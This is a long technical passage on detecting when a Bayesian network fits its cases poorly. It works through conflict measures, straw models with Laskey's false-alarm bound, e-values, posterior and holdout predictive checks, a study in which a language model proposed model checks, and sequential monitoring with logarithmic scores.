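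The positive values here are tiny, the largest being 0.029, because X and Y are almost independent. Any sensible threshold would ignore them. The four-finding network is more of a problem in practice. Its findings depend strongly on one another, and the conflict is still positive for every patient with one or two findings, so an alarm at zero would have a false-alarm rate of about 17% among the patients the network covers. Raising the threshold to 2 leaves only the patients with two findings and cuts the rate to 1.7%, but a user has to list the patterns or simulate cases to learn this, which the conflict measure was supposed to help them avoid. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the significance of particular positive values needs further study.

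Laskey does find that, in general, the conflict is never positive when averaged over the cases that the network itself would generate. The average of the ratio inside the logarithm is the sum, over all combinations of findings, of P(e) times the product of the separate probabilities divided by P(e). P(e) cancels, leaving the sum of the products, which is 1. The average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the average conflict can't exceed the logarithm of 1, which is zero. It is exactly zero only if the findings are independent, and it becomes more negative the more strongly they depend on one another.

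In Laskey's table the average is about −0.00007. In the four-finding network it is −0.62, and −0.50 of that comes from the 6.6% of patients who have all four findings. A small group of very coherent cases can therefore pull the average well below zero while many of the other cases score above zero. The average describes long runs of patients, so it does little to rule out a positive score for the next one. Laskey also proves that large positive values are improbable when the network fits, which is more useful for a single case.

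Laskey treats the numerator as a probability model in which each finding keeps its usual frequency but is independent of the others. A positive conflict means that this model gave the observed findings a higher probability than the network did. Builders include findings in a diagnostic network because they expect them to be related through the diseases, so Laskey takes a positive conflict as a sign that the combination is typical of none of the diseases. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, adapt the measure to check another system's outputs against its inputs. They interpret a positive value more cautiously, as showing only that the input has made the output less probable. Whether that justifies an alarm may depend on the application.

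## Comparison with a deliberately crude model

In her 1991 paper, Laskey works out when comparing a network with a cruder model is justified, and shows that the cruder model does not have to treat the findings as independent.

### The network as part of a mixture

Laskey supposes that the network's assumptions hold with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. In the remaining cases the evidence comes from some other distribution, which nobody has specified. The true probability of any configuration x is then a mixture:

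P(x) = (1 − ε) × P_net(x) + ε × P_alt(x)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assumptions have failed, given evidence e, is

ε* = ε × P_alt(e) / [(1 − ε) × P_net(e) + ε × P_alt(e)]

Dividing by 1 − ε*, which has the same denominator, gives the odds formula from the discussion of the surprise index, now written with ε:

ε* / (1 − ε*) = ε / (1 − ε) × P_alt(e) / P_net(e)

The correct probability of a diagnosis d is also a mixture, with ε* as the new weight:

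P(d | e) = (1 − ε*) × P_net(d | e) + ε* × P_alt(d | e)

In the earlier example, an unlisted disease affects 1% of the people without D and always produces the first two findings. Here ε is 0.9%, so the prior odds are about 1 to 110. The unlisted disease produces the first two findings and no others with probability 0.95², or 0.9025, whereas the network assigns that pattern a probability of 0.00284. The ratio is 318, which raises the odds to 2.9 to 1, matching the 74% chance of the unlisted disease stated earlier. The network's 28.5% for D applies only to the remaining 26%, so the correct probability of D is 7.4%.

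Before any evidence arrives, the network's probability for an event can be wrong by at most ε. Laskey points out that the error can exceed ε once the network conditions on evidence. In the example, it grows from less than one percentage point to 21 percentage points.

The odds formula cannot be used directly because it requires P_alt(e). Calculating P_alt(e) would mean modeling all the conditions that the network leaves out, which is the work the builders chose a small model to avoid. As Laskey puts it, you would need to have already revised the model to find out whether it needs revising. Statistical hypothesis tests usually avoid this circularity by assuming that a well-formulated alternative is already available.

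### Straw models and their guarantee

Laskey's way out is to replace the unknown alternative with a straw model. This is a distribution that is easy to compute and reflects some of the expert's intuitions about how the network could go wrong. The modeller thinks about situations in which the network would not apply and how its predictions would fail in them, then writes down something simple that would fit such evidence better. Nobody has to believe it. The measure of suspicion is

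c = log₂ [ P_straw(e) / P_net(e) ]

If the straw model has independent findings, each with its usual frequency, c is the conflict measure.

Laskey proves that if the network is right, the probability that c exceeds K is at most 2⁻ᴷ, whatever the straw model. Let A be the set of all evidence for which P_straw(e) > 2ᴷ × P_net(e). Adding up this inequality over A gives

P_net(A) ≤ 2⁻ᴷ × P_straw(A) ≤ 2⁻ᴷ

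where the last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. (Kim and Valtorta print the result as an equality, but it is only an upper limit.)

This gives the conflict measure the false-alarm guarantee it lacked. A threshold of 6.64 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, without listing patterns or simulating cases. For Mr Holmes's conflict of 4.5, the bound is 4.4%, not far above his surprise index of 3%. For the MUNIN findings with the wrong amplitude, which scored 23.3, the bound is below one in ten million.

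Statisticians now study such ratios under the name of e-values. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains them through a bet. A sceptic pays one unit for a ticket that pays P_straw(e) / P_net(e) units once the evidence is known. If the network is right, the average payoff is no more than the price, and according to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), no cleverness in designing the bet can change that. A payoff of 100 units is therefore a reason to doubt the network. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) derives the general form of Laskey's bound from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. (Ratios from successive cases can be multiplied, since under the correct model their running product is expected to stay where it is, as Laskey shows in *The Bounded Bayesian* (1992).)

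The straw model must be chosen before the evidence is known. Laskey warns in a footnote that someone can always construct a model after seeing the data that predicts it exactly. In the four-finding network, a model built this way gives a ratio of 352 for any patient with two findings and 135 for any patient with three. An alarm set at a ratio of 100 should have a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but the rate is 4.7% when a new straw model is built for each patient from that patient's findings.

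### Independence against a uniform distribution

An even cruder straw model for the four-finding network treats each finding as a fair coin toss, so each of the sixteen patterns has a probability of 1/16. The table compares its ratios with those of the independence model.

| Findings present | Ratio with independent findings | Ratio with a uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
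| 2 | 4.8 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.95 |

For a patient with two findings, the independence model gives a ratio of 4.8 and a bound of 1/4.8, or 0.21. The uniform model gives a ratio of 22 and a bound of 0.045. The exact probability of a ratio that high is 0.017 for both models, because only the two-finding patterns reach it. Both bounds are valid, but the one from independence is twelve times the exact probability. A user who wants a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5% has to set the threshold at a ratio of 20. This rule flags patients with two findings under the uniform model but flags no one under independence.

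The uniform model does better here because it doesn't assign the findings a low probability. Under independence each finding is present in only 13.5% of patients, so two together are improbable under the straw model too. The uniform model does worse on the row for three findings, which are typical of D. The independence model correctly scores them as coherent, but the uniform model gives them a ratio of 8.4. Its numerator is the same for every pattern, so it ranks patterns only by how improbable they are under the network, just as the surprise index does.

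A uniform model can also be too crude to reveal a poor fit. Suppose Laskey's weighted coin, which should land heads 90% of the time, lands heads 80 times in 100. The probability of 80 or fewer heads is about 0.2% if the coin's description is correct. But the uniform model gives equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the observed sequence is nearly three million times less probable under it than under the coin's description. The uniform model fits better only when there are 73 heads or fewer. A straw model with an 80% chance of heads would have made the observed sequence 85 times more probable than the coin's description does, but it would have to be chosen in advance.

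### The two-layer model

Kim and Valtorta wanted a straw model that a program could build from the network itself. The builder labels each variable as a target (to be diagnosed), evidence, or other. The program deletes the "other" variables, such as age or weight, and draws an arrow from every target to every evidence variable, which leaves two layers. It fills in the probability tables by entering each combination of target values into the original network and reading off the probability of each finding. The targets keep their overall frequencies but become independent of each other. When something odd in the input involves the deleted variables, the two-layer model should fit better than the original network.

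Their demonstration uses the invented cancer network, in which a palpable lump and diabetes conflict until a positive X-ray hides the conflict. The text mistakenly gives the findings as a lump and no diabetes, but the printed probability of 0.0452 is for a lump with diabetes. Recomputing from the tables gives a lump without diabetes a probability of 0.206, higher than if the two findings were independent, so they don't conflict.

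With a lump and diabetes, the two-layer model gives 0.062, the same value as the independence model. The values match because each finding depends on only one of the cancers, and the cancers are independent in the two-layer model. The values differ once the X-ray is added, because either cancer can cause a positive result.

| Findings | Network | Independent findings | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
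| Lump and diabetes | 0.0452 | 0.0620 | 0.0620 |
| Lump, diabetes and positive X-ray | 0.0388 | 0.0226 | 0.0551 |

For all three findings, the ratio is 0.58 with the independence model and 1.42 with the two-layer model. Kim and Valtorta conclude that the two-layer model detects a conflict that the independence model misses. It does so because it leaves out gender and alcohol. In the network, breast cancer occurs mostly in women and liver cancer mostly in men, who drink more, so only 2.8% of people have both. Without these variables, the figure rises to 4.9%, and findings that suggest both cancers become more probable.

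A ratio of 1.42 is very weak evidence, however. By Laskey's bound, a correct network would produce a ratio at least this high in at most 70% of cases. (The exact figure is 3.9%, since no other combination of these three findings scores as high.) More findings of the same kind could not raise the ratio much. The network and the straw model assign the same probabilities to findings given each combination of cancers and differ only in how common the combinations are, so the ratio can never exceed 4.9/2.8, or about 1.7, and an alarm threshold of 20 would never be reached.

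The network may also cover this patient. Given the three findings, it puts the probability of both cancers at 62%, which is a reasonable diagnosis for a rare combination. Kim and Valtorta acknowledge that a positive value doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad. They tried their program on several examples and recommended tests on more realistic networks. They also left open how quickly the tables grow. With ten two-valued targets, every finding would need a table with 1,024 rows.

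### "Other" states inside the network

The MUNIN team put the alternative inside the network by adding "other" states and variables. In the Mr Holmes example, Jensen and colleagues suggest an "other" cause of the alarm to cover lightning, floods and baseballs through windows. The burglary variable could also have an "other" state for the day his mistress forgets the code. Unlike a straw model, this method gives a probability that something unlisted is happening and lowers the probabilities of the listed diagnoses accordingly.

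Nobody knows what probabilities to give an unknown cause, and the evidence doesn't settle it, but the choice affects the diagnosis. Suppose the disease node of the four-finding network gets a third value, "other", with a prior of 1%, and each finding is present in half the patients with "other". For a patient with two findings, the probability of "other" is then 18%, and that of D falls from 28.5% to 23%. With a prior of 0.1%, the probability of "other" is 2%. If the prior stays at 1% but each finding is as frequent under "other" as it usually is, 13.5%, the probability of "other" is 5%.

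"Other" states respond only to local evidence and enlarge the junction tree. A straw model avoids both problems because it stays outside the network and scores all the evidence together. Jensen and colleagues add that "other" states are hard to use when variables are not discrete.

Someone still has to choose a straw model's probabilities, but a poor choice does less harm than a badly chosen "other" state, which changes the diagnosis of every patient. A badly chosen straw model misses failures, but its false alarms stay within Laskey's bound.

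If "other" stands for known conditions, its probability tables can be estimated from data. In *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses*, Aronis, Ye and colleagues (2024) used records from emergency departments in Pennsylvania to build Bayesian networks for four respiratory viruses and a fifth for "other". They trained the fifth on 59,428 August visits by patients who had no tests for those viruses. This network covers injuries, heart problems and diabetic emergencies, so it describes ordinary patients well but contains nothing about a new virus. To look for one, they added a separate check on the probability of each day's data. During the months when a new virus was probably circulating, the system's estimates for RSV, one of the four known viruses, differed markedly from the laboratory counts. The researchers suggest that the new disease may have caused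 the difference.

### Failures that the designer did not foresee

Laskey's 1990 paper distinguished exceptions that are listed with the model, those that can easily be regenerated, those that further search would find, and those that are not represented anywhere in the system. The last kind is the hardest for a straw model to capture, because the model's designer has no description of the exception to work from.

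*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes that, against a single distribution, every optimal e-value is a likelihood ratio for some "implicit or explicit" alternative. Someone who picks a different score with the same guarantee to avoid committing to an alternative has still picked one, perhaps without knowing what it is.

The straw model doesn't have to be accurate. Averaged over cases from an unforeseen source, c is positive whenever the straw model is closer to that source than the network is, in the information-theoretic sense. For example, the uniform model was not designed to detect the unlisted disease, but the ratio is 22 for the 90% of patients with that disease who have exactly its two characteristic findings.

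The ratio also can't exceed 1/P_net(e), because no straw model can give the evidence a probability above 1. If an unlisted disease produces all four findings, the ratio can be at most 15, and only a model that predicted exactly that pattern with certainty would reach it. The ratio would then also be 15 for the 6.6% of covered patients who have all four findings.

Averaging over many straw models can help prepare for unknown failures. The average is itself a probability distribution, so Laskey's bound still applies. For the coin that landed heads 80 times, weighting every possible bias from 0 to 1 equally gives a ratio of 8.5. This is a tenth of the ratio for the well-chosen straw coin, but it requires no guess about the bias.

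Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*, apply this idea to emergency departments in Utah. Their program, DUDE, examines patients with flu-like illness who tested negative for four known viruses. It estimates from an earlier period how often each of 65 findings occurs. It then compares two explanations of the most recent four weeks, one in which all the patients have the usual background illnesses and one in which some have a new disease. DUDE doesn't know how often the new disease would produce each finding, so it averages over all rates from 0 to 1. For a single patient, this makes every finding as likely to be present as absent, as in the uniform straw model. DUDE gets its power from groups of patients, because a new disease should produce each finding at the same rate in all of them.

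When Aronis and colleagues ran DUDE on past records, the ratio first passed 1 on 14 September 2014 and then rose steeply. The cause appears to have been enterovirus D68, which the program had no description of. Officials at a Salt Lake City children's hospital had suspected it by 8 September, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention confirmed it in Utah by 23 September. Laskey's bound gives no guarantee for a ratio just above 1, so the later rise is stronger evidence than the first crossing.

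DUDE could not have detected the paralysis that the virus sometimes causes, which was not among its 65 findings. Aronis and colleagues also tried a refinement that used only the 30% of patients with the most unusual findings. When they tested it on influenza and two other known diseases, treating each in turn as unknown, it generally detected the outbreaks sooner for the same number of false alarms. But its ratio never passed 1 on the enterovirus outbreak, which nobody had tuned it for.

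## Predictive checks on a batch of inputs

A predictive check simulates many batches of data from the model and shows where the real batch falls among them. Under the four-finding network, for example, an average of 1.7 patients in every hundred have exactly two findings. One such patient is therefore little evidence of a poor fit, but six in a hundred would be harder to explain by chance.

Box's p-value does this with data simulated from the prior. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave a formal definition to a version that simulates from the posterior. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, then extended it to statistics that depend on unknown quantities as well as on the data. They call such a statistic a discrepancy. The posterior predictive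 check has four steps:

1. Draw values for the model's parameters and hidden variables from their posterior distribution given the data.
2. Use these values to simulate a replicated data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute the discrepancy for the real data and for the replicated data, using the same drawn values in both.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the replicated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

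With y for the data, θ for the unknown quantities and D for the discrepancy, the proportion in the last step estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

p = P( D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y )

Gelman and colleagues think of the replicated data as the data we would see if someone repeated today's experiment tomorrow with the same unknown θ. They prefer plotting the real value against the simulated ones to reporting a p-value alone. They ask whether a model is good enough for its purpose, since hardly any model is exactly true.

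The motivating example is a brain scan that sorts millions of gamma-ray detections into 22,464 bins and counts those in each. The usual chi-squared discrepancy, which sums the scaled squared differences between observed and expected counts, was about 30,000. A correct model would be very unlikely to produce a value above 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. But a value of 20,000 or 22,000 would have been hard to judge, because the image had been fitted to the same counts, which lowers the discrepancy by an amount that no standard formula gives. Simulation can provide the values needed for comparison.

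### When the tables are fixed

A fixed network has no parameters left to estimate, so a user can simulate batches directly from its tables. The guide to Stan, a programming language for statistical models, treats prior and posterior predictive checks as the same idea, with the prior check conditioned on no data and the posterior check on the observed data. A check on a fixed network is a prior predictive check. Some discrepancies can be checked without simulation. For example, the number of patients with exactly two findings follows a binomial distribution, which gives a probability of 0.0075 for six or more in a hundred.

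The simulated patients should have the same tests as the real ones. Gelman and colleagues allow for this by holding some features of the data, such as the sample size, constant across replications.

The user also has to decide how to simulate the hidden variables. In the four-finding network, the program can simulate new patients, drawing their diseases from the prior, or simulate new tests on the same patients, drawing their diseases from their posteriors. Suppose the prevalence of D has risen from 10% to 30%, and 20 patients in a batch of 100 have all four findings. If the program simulates new patients, an average of 6.6 per batch have all four findings, and the probability of 20 or more is about seven in a million. If it simulates new tests on the same patients, about 29 have D and about 19 have all four findings. The check then misses the change because the simulated batches reflect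 the higher prevalence, so the program has to simulate new patients to detect a change in the population.

If the builders kept the counts that the tables came from, they know how uncertain the tables are. They can then draw a set of tables from the posterior given the training data, simulate a batch of new patients from it, and repeat with another set. Gelman and colleagues call this a mixed predictive distribution, because the tables, which all patients in a batch share, come from the posterior, while each patient gets new hidden variables.

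Uncertainty about the prevalence can greatly change the result of a check. Suppose later examinations find D in 18 of 100 new patients. If the prevalence is exactly 10%, the probability of 18 or more cases is 0.010. If 10% is instead the mean of a posterior that carries the weight of only 50 patients, five of them with D, the probability is 0.086. Each new patient still has a 10% chance of D on average, but the patients are no longer independent because they all share the same unknown prevalence. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, warns that common ways of evaluating neural networks overlook this dependence and can therefore reject a good model or accept a bad one.

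The value of 0.010 suggests that the frozen table is wrong for these patients, so it is the relevant value for deciding whether to keep using the table. The value of 0.086 is weaker evidence that the patients come from a different population than the training records, since 50 records could easily have given a poor estimate of the prevalence.

### Checks on the training data

A predictive check can become useless if it tests a model on the same data used to build it. Suppose a program estimates the frequency of a finding from 1,000 records, 300 of them positive. Data sets simulated from the fitted model will have about 300 positives on average, so the p-value for the number of positives will be close to one half. The p-value would also have been close to one half if 600 records had been positive.

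Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through a case in which the model has entirely the wrong shape. The model says that the observations follow a normal distribution with known variance σ² and an unknown mean, which has a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The discrepancy is the average of the n observations, ȳ. The posterior predictive p-value is then

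p = 1 − Φ( (1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ), where ρ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/n)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, 1 − ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n but the denominator only in proportion to 1/√n, so the fraction goes to zero and p goes to one half. With 100 observations and both variances equal to 1, an average three prior standard deviations away from μ₀ still gives a p-value of 0.42.

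This argument does not require the data to be normal. Moran and colleagues instead draw the data from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that the average never converges, and the p-value still goes to one half. The formula measures only the distance between the posterior mean and the sample mean, which is small in any large sample.

Other statisticians had proposed correcting such p-values by comparing them with the p-values of simulated data sets. In this example, the corrected p-values are uniformly distributed, as they should be when the model is correct, but they are also uniform for the Cauchy data. The correction can't reveal the misfit because it only rescales p-values that contain no information about it.

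Moran and colleagues instead hold out part of the data. Their holdout predictive check computes the posterior from the rest of the data and the observed value of the discrepancy from the held-out part. They prove that, for large samples, the p-values are uniform if the model is right and the discrepancy is approximately normally distributed. With the Cauchy data, the average of the held-out observations differs from the average of the rest by more than the model predicts, and the probability of rejecting the model approaches one as the sample grows.

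Three experiments compared the two checks. The first fitted 100 regression coefficients to only 50 simulated observations. When the prior let the coefficients take large values, the model overfitted, and the holdout check rejected it. The ordinary check's p-value stayed near one half, with or without the corrections. Box's check also detected the problem, but only when the prior was even looser.

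The second used topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. The models learned their topics from 100,000 *New York Times* articles, and the checks used 1,000 articles. The holdout check split each article in half, inferred its mixture of topics from one half, and tested that mixture on the other. It began to reject models with more than 200 topics, while the ordinary check accepted models with up to 1,000. Moran and colleagues explain that 1,000 topics allow one per word, but they give the vocabulary as 5,000 words. Neither check rejected models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues report something similar for other mixture models, which compensate for having too few components by spreading their predictions widely.

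In the third experiment, a model that assumes linear relationships was fitted to data with curved ones. The holdout check rejected it in 63.2% of trials and the ordinary check in 12.6%. When the relationships were linear, the holdout p-values were not exactly uniform, but they varied much more than the ordinary p-values, which stayed near 0.5.

Splitting the data makes each part smaller, makes the result depend on the split, and rules out any discrepancy that needs all the observations together. A fixed network avoids these problems because its tables were finished before the new inputs arrived, so every new case is a holdout case. If somebody adjusts the tables to fit new cases, those cases are no longer holdout cases for checking the network.

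A failed check on a random part of the training data suggests a problem with the model, because that part comes from the same source as the rest. New inputs may also fail because the population has changed, so running the check on both helps to distinguish the two causes.

### Choosing the discrepancy

Training data can still reveal a misfit in something the model was not fitted to reproduce. Moran and colleagues explain that the p-value approaches one half when the discrepancy closely tracks the estimated parameters, and is calibrated when the two are independent. Estimating the four-finding network's tables from diagnosed patients makes the network match how often each finding occurs with and without D. The tables are not fitted to how often two findings occur together, so a check on pairs can still fail.

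The choice matters just as much on new data. Here are the numbers of patients with each of six two-finding patterns in a batch of 100, next to the numbers expected under the network.

| Findings present | Expected patients | Patients in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 74 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 6 |

These patients can be arranged so that two of the findings occur 13 times each and the other two 14 times each. The expected count under the network is 13.5 for every finding, so these are the closest possible whole numbers. Four discrepancies give very different p-values for this batch. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed.

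| Discrepancy | Expected | Observed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the first finding | 13.5 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Findings in the whole batch | 54 | 54 | 0.50 |
| Minus the natural logarithm of the batch's probability | 115.5 | 123.4 | 0.29 |
| Patients with exactly two findings | 1.7 | 6 | 0.0075 |

A laboratory that monitors each test separately would see nothing unusual here. The extra two-finding patients affect the logarithm, but the numbers of patients with one, three or four findings vary enough between batches to hide the effect. Tran, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference*, distinguish omnibus discrepancies, which summarise the data as a whole, from targeted ones, which summarise one aspect. An omnibus discrepancy is sensible when nobody knows what fault to expect, but it often needs a larger batch to detect a specific one.

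A more specific discrepancy can detect a smaller fault. Suppose that only four patients have two findings, but all four have the same two, as they might if a disease missing from the network had caused them. If the discrepancy is the number of patients with two findings, the p-value is 0.092. If it is the largest number of patients who share the same two findings, the p-value is 0.0012. But this second discrepancy would miss six patients who each have a different pair of findings, which might result from a fault in how the laboratory records its results.

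*The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes data that pass a check as consistent with the model. The batch above is consistent with the network in three of four respects, so a report that a network has passed should name the discrepancy used. Some assumptions cannot be tested with any discrepancy. Tran and colleagues, who check models of treatment effects, point out that nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment, so no data can show how the two outcomes are correlated.

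Trying many discrepancies raises the false-alarm rate. The Bonferroni correction, the usual protection, multiplies each p-value by the number of checks. If the user had tried ten discrepancies on the batch, a p-value of 0.0075 would become 0.075, which is above a 5% threshold. Choosing a discrepancy after looking at the data is worse, because the user can't say how many others would have seemed just as natural for a different batch. It is safer to treat an oddity in one batch as a hypothesis to test on the next.

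### Comparing hidden variables with their priors

In *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, Seth, Murray and Williams (2017) look for misfit in the hidden variables instead. A program can generate a patient by drawing a disease from the prior and then drawing findings given that disease. It can also draw the findings first, from the network's overall distribution of findings, and then draw a disease from the posterior given those findings. Both methods produce the same distribution of patients. So if real findings come from the distribution that the network describes, diseases drawn from the patients' posteriors, one per patient, will follow the prior.

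One draw is not enough to compare with a distribution, so Seth and colleagues pool draws for variables that have the same prior. In the four-finding network, this means drawing D once for each patient in the batch and comparing the share of draws in which D is present with the expected 10%. The draws must come from different patients, because a patient with all four findings will get D in nearly every draw even when the network fits.

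This check easily detects the rise in prevalence to 30%, since about 29 of the 100 draws will be positive. It does not detect the six patients with two findings, because the posterior probabilities in that batch add up to 9.7, close to the 10 the network expects. Seth and colleagues also suggest comparing the observed data with what the model predicts given the drawn hidden values. In this batch, that would mean checking whether the findings are still independent among the patients drawn as not having D, most of whom should have at most one finding.

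The check is also weak when the findings provide little information about a hidden variable. The variable's posterior is then almost the same as its prior, so the draws will match the prior whether or not the prior is right.

The method has the advantage of needing no simulated data sets, and the model's structure suggests what to compare. Seth and colleagues tried it on three kinds of data. They modeled 50,000 small patches of photographs, building each patch from 16 hidden quantities that were assumed to be independent and normally distributed. The pooled draws of these quantities were more concentrated around zero than the prior predicted, and the spread of one quantity depended on the size of another. Replacing the normal prior with a mixture of eight normal distributions captured both features and made simulated patches more like real ones. A formal test still rejected the new prior,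 though with 800,000 pooled values it would detect very small differences.

The second data set recorded the positions and head angles of six dancing honey bees. Seth and colleagues compared a model with one pattern of movement to a model that switches between three, for turning left, turning right and waggling. They pooled the random parts of the hidden steps, which should be normally distributed and unrelated from one step to the next if the model fits. The switching model fitted better on a test of correlations for four bees, no better for the fifth and worse for the sixth. It also poorly identified when the movement changed for three bees, including the last two.

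The third was a monthly record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, starting in 1958. A model that assumed only smooth variation gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The hidden components with unexpectedly large values followed a yearly cycle and an upward trend. Adding a yearly cycle raised the p-value to 0.08, and adding a long-term trend raised it to 0.55.

This last example best shows how the method can guide a revision, because the components that failed were recognisable as something missing from the model. The final 0.55 is weaker evidence that the revision succeeded, because Seth and colleagues centred the priors on values that already fitted the record and revised the model twice before the last test. They say their approach avoids using the data twice, which is true if the priors are fixed in advance. A fixed network automatically meets that condition on new cases.

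### Discrepancies proposed by a language model

People usually choose discrepancies from their knowledge of the subject and of the model's weak points. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. It received a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model, but not the data, and wrote discrepancies as short programs. A conventional program then calculated posterior predictive p-values and applied the Bonferroni correction, so the language model could propose a pointless comparison but didn't determine which differences were significant.

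Li and colleagues tested this on simulated data for which they knew whether the statistical model was right. In one case, the data had more extreme values than the model's normal distribution predicted, and the language model proposed checking kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Across the tests, the language model's 24 proposals detected more faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance at every false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate also stayed close to the chosen threshold.

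Another test used synthetic measurements of radon in houses and a model that omitted the floor where each was taken. Of twenty criticisms, five were statistically significant, and four of these identified floor as the missing variable. When a language model criticised the predictions directly, without a significance test, the resulting revisions often added irrelevant variables too.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to 36 pairs of real data sets and models written by experts. Many of the proposed checks compared subgroups, such as the spread of radon levels in basements and on first floors, where a figure for all houses together showed no problem. A second language model revised the experts' models in response to the checks. The revised model predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors in 82% of comparisons, and worse by that margin in 6%. Revisions guided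 by the checks also beat revisions based on the code alone by that margin in 53% of comparisons, and lost by it in 29%.

The language model was not given the data, so it missed some obvious faults, such as a model of mesquite bushes that could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. The p-values were also computed from the data used to fit the models, so a discrepancy that the fit already reproduced would have revealed nothing. Checking a fixed network on new cases would avoid this second problem, and the network's graph and tables could replace the code. Later language models may well propose better discrepancies than GPT-4 Turbo did, but each additional proposal makes the Bonferroni correction stricter. With 24 proposals, the six patients with two findings would have a corrected p-value of 0.18.

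## Monitoring a sequence of cases

A batch check gives a result only once the batch is complete. In a clinic, patients arrive one at a time, and a user may want to know after each one whether the network still fits. A monitor keeps a running total of how badly the network has predicted the cases so far and compares it with the total expected if the network's probabilities were correct.

### Judging a network by its forecasts

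Most monitors follow an approach that Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, named "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". It treats the model as a forecaster that gives probabilities for each observation before it arrives. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a later set of slides, Dawid states the principle that the assessment should depend only on the outcomes and on the forecasts the model actually made for them. The theory behind the model and how the model might have behaved on another sequence are irrelevant.

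For a network, this means scoring each patient on the tests that the patient had. This avoids a difficulty with the surprise index, which was deciding which other tests a doctor might have ordered. The principle still allows a check to use the probabilities of results that did not occur, provided the network issued those probabilities as part of a forecast.

P-values are harder to reconcile with the principle because they generally depend on the model's whole joint distribution, including forecasts it never made, as Dawid and Vovk (1999) point out in *Prequential probability*. They also show that for some statistics this dependence vanishes as the data accumulate. The standardised total below is one of these statistics.

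### The logarithmic score and its standardised total

The logarithmic score of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An outcome with probability 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.6, so lower scores are better.

Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (2013, first published in 1989), call the logarithmic score strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating their true probabilities. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property, because someone who believes that rain has a 60% chance would do best to announce 100%. The logarithmic score also penalises confident mistakes very heavily, and the penalty is infinite if an event given probability zero occurs. This is a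 problem in practice. In a trial of their judgment, three heart specialists gave probability zero to 3,210 possible events, and 74 of them occurred.

Logarithmic scores add up to minus the logarithm of the joint probability of all the data, so the total doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Inference already produces P(e), which a program can use to calculate each case's contribution.

To tell whether a total is too high, Spiegelhalter and colleagues compare it with its expected value under the model. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that the network gives to value y in case i, the score Sᵢ has the expectation and variance

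Eᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y)

Vᵢ = Σ pᵢ(y) [log pᵢ(y)]² − Eᵢ²

where the sums run over all the values that y could take. The standardised total after N cases is

Z = (ΣSᵢ − ΣEᵢ) / √ΣVᵢ

When the network fits and N is large, Z is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If a case lacks the variable being scored, its S, E and V are all zero.

In the four-finding network, the score of a whole pattern has an expectation of 1.155 and a standard deviation of 1.469.

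| Findings present | Score | Score minus expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.84 |
| 1 | 3.25 | +2.10 |
| 2 | 5.86 | +4.71 |
| 3 | 4.91 | +3.75 |
| 4 | 2.72 | +1.57 |

If the prevalence of D rises from 10% to 30%, the average score rises by 0.52 per patient, and Z reaches 1.96 on average after about 30 patients. Z is much worse at detecting the batch of 100 in which six patients had two findings. Its value there is only 0.54, for the same reason that the batch's log probability looked ordinary.

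The score also cannot detect a change in the frequency of a two-valued variable if the network gives both values a fixed probability of one half. Each outcome then scores 0.69 and the variance is zero, so the total would equal its expected value under the network even if the finding started appearing in every patient. For any other fixed probability, Z reduces to a standardised count of the rarer value. Dawid's slides give a version for two-valued outcomes that avoids this problem by summing the differences between outcomes and forecast probabilities, without taking logarithms.

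### What the monitors measure

Spiegelhalter and colleagues apply the score to different parts of the network's output.

A parent-child monitor checks one row of one variable's probability table. It uses only the cases in which the variable's parents have that row's combination of values, and scores the variable's value against the row. It can be used only where the variable and all its parents are observed.

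A node monitor checks the forecasts for one variable, and it has two versions. The unconditional version scores the variable's value against its probability before any evidence from the case is entered. The conditional version enters all the other findings in the case first, then scores the value against the updated probability. A modified junction tree algorithm can compute these updated probabilities for all the findings together, without a separate run of inference for each one.

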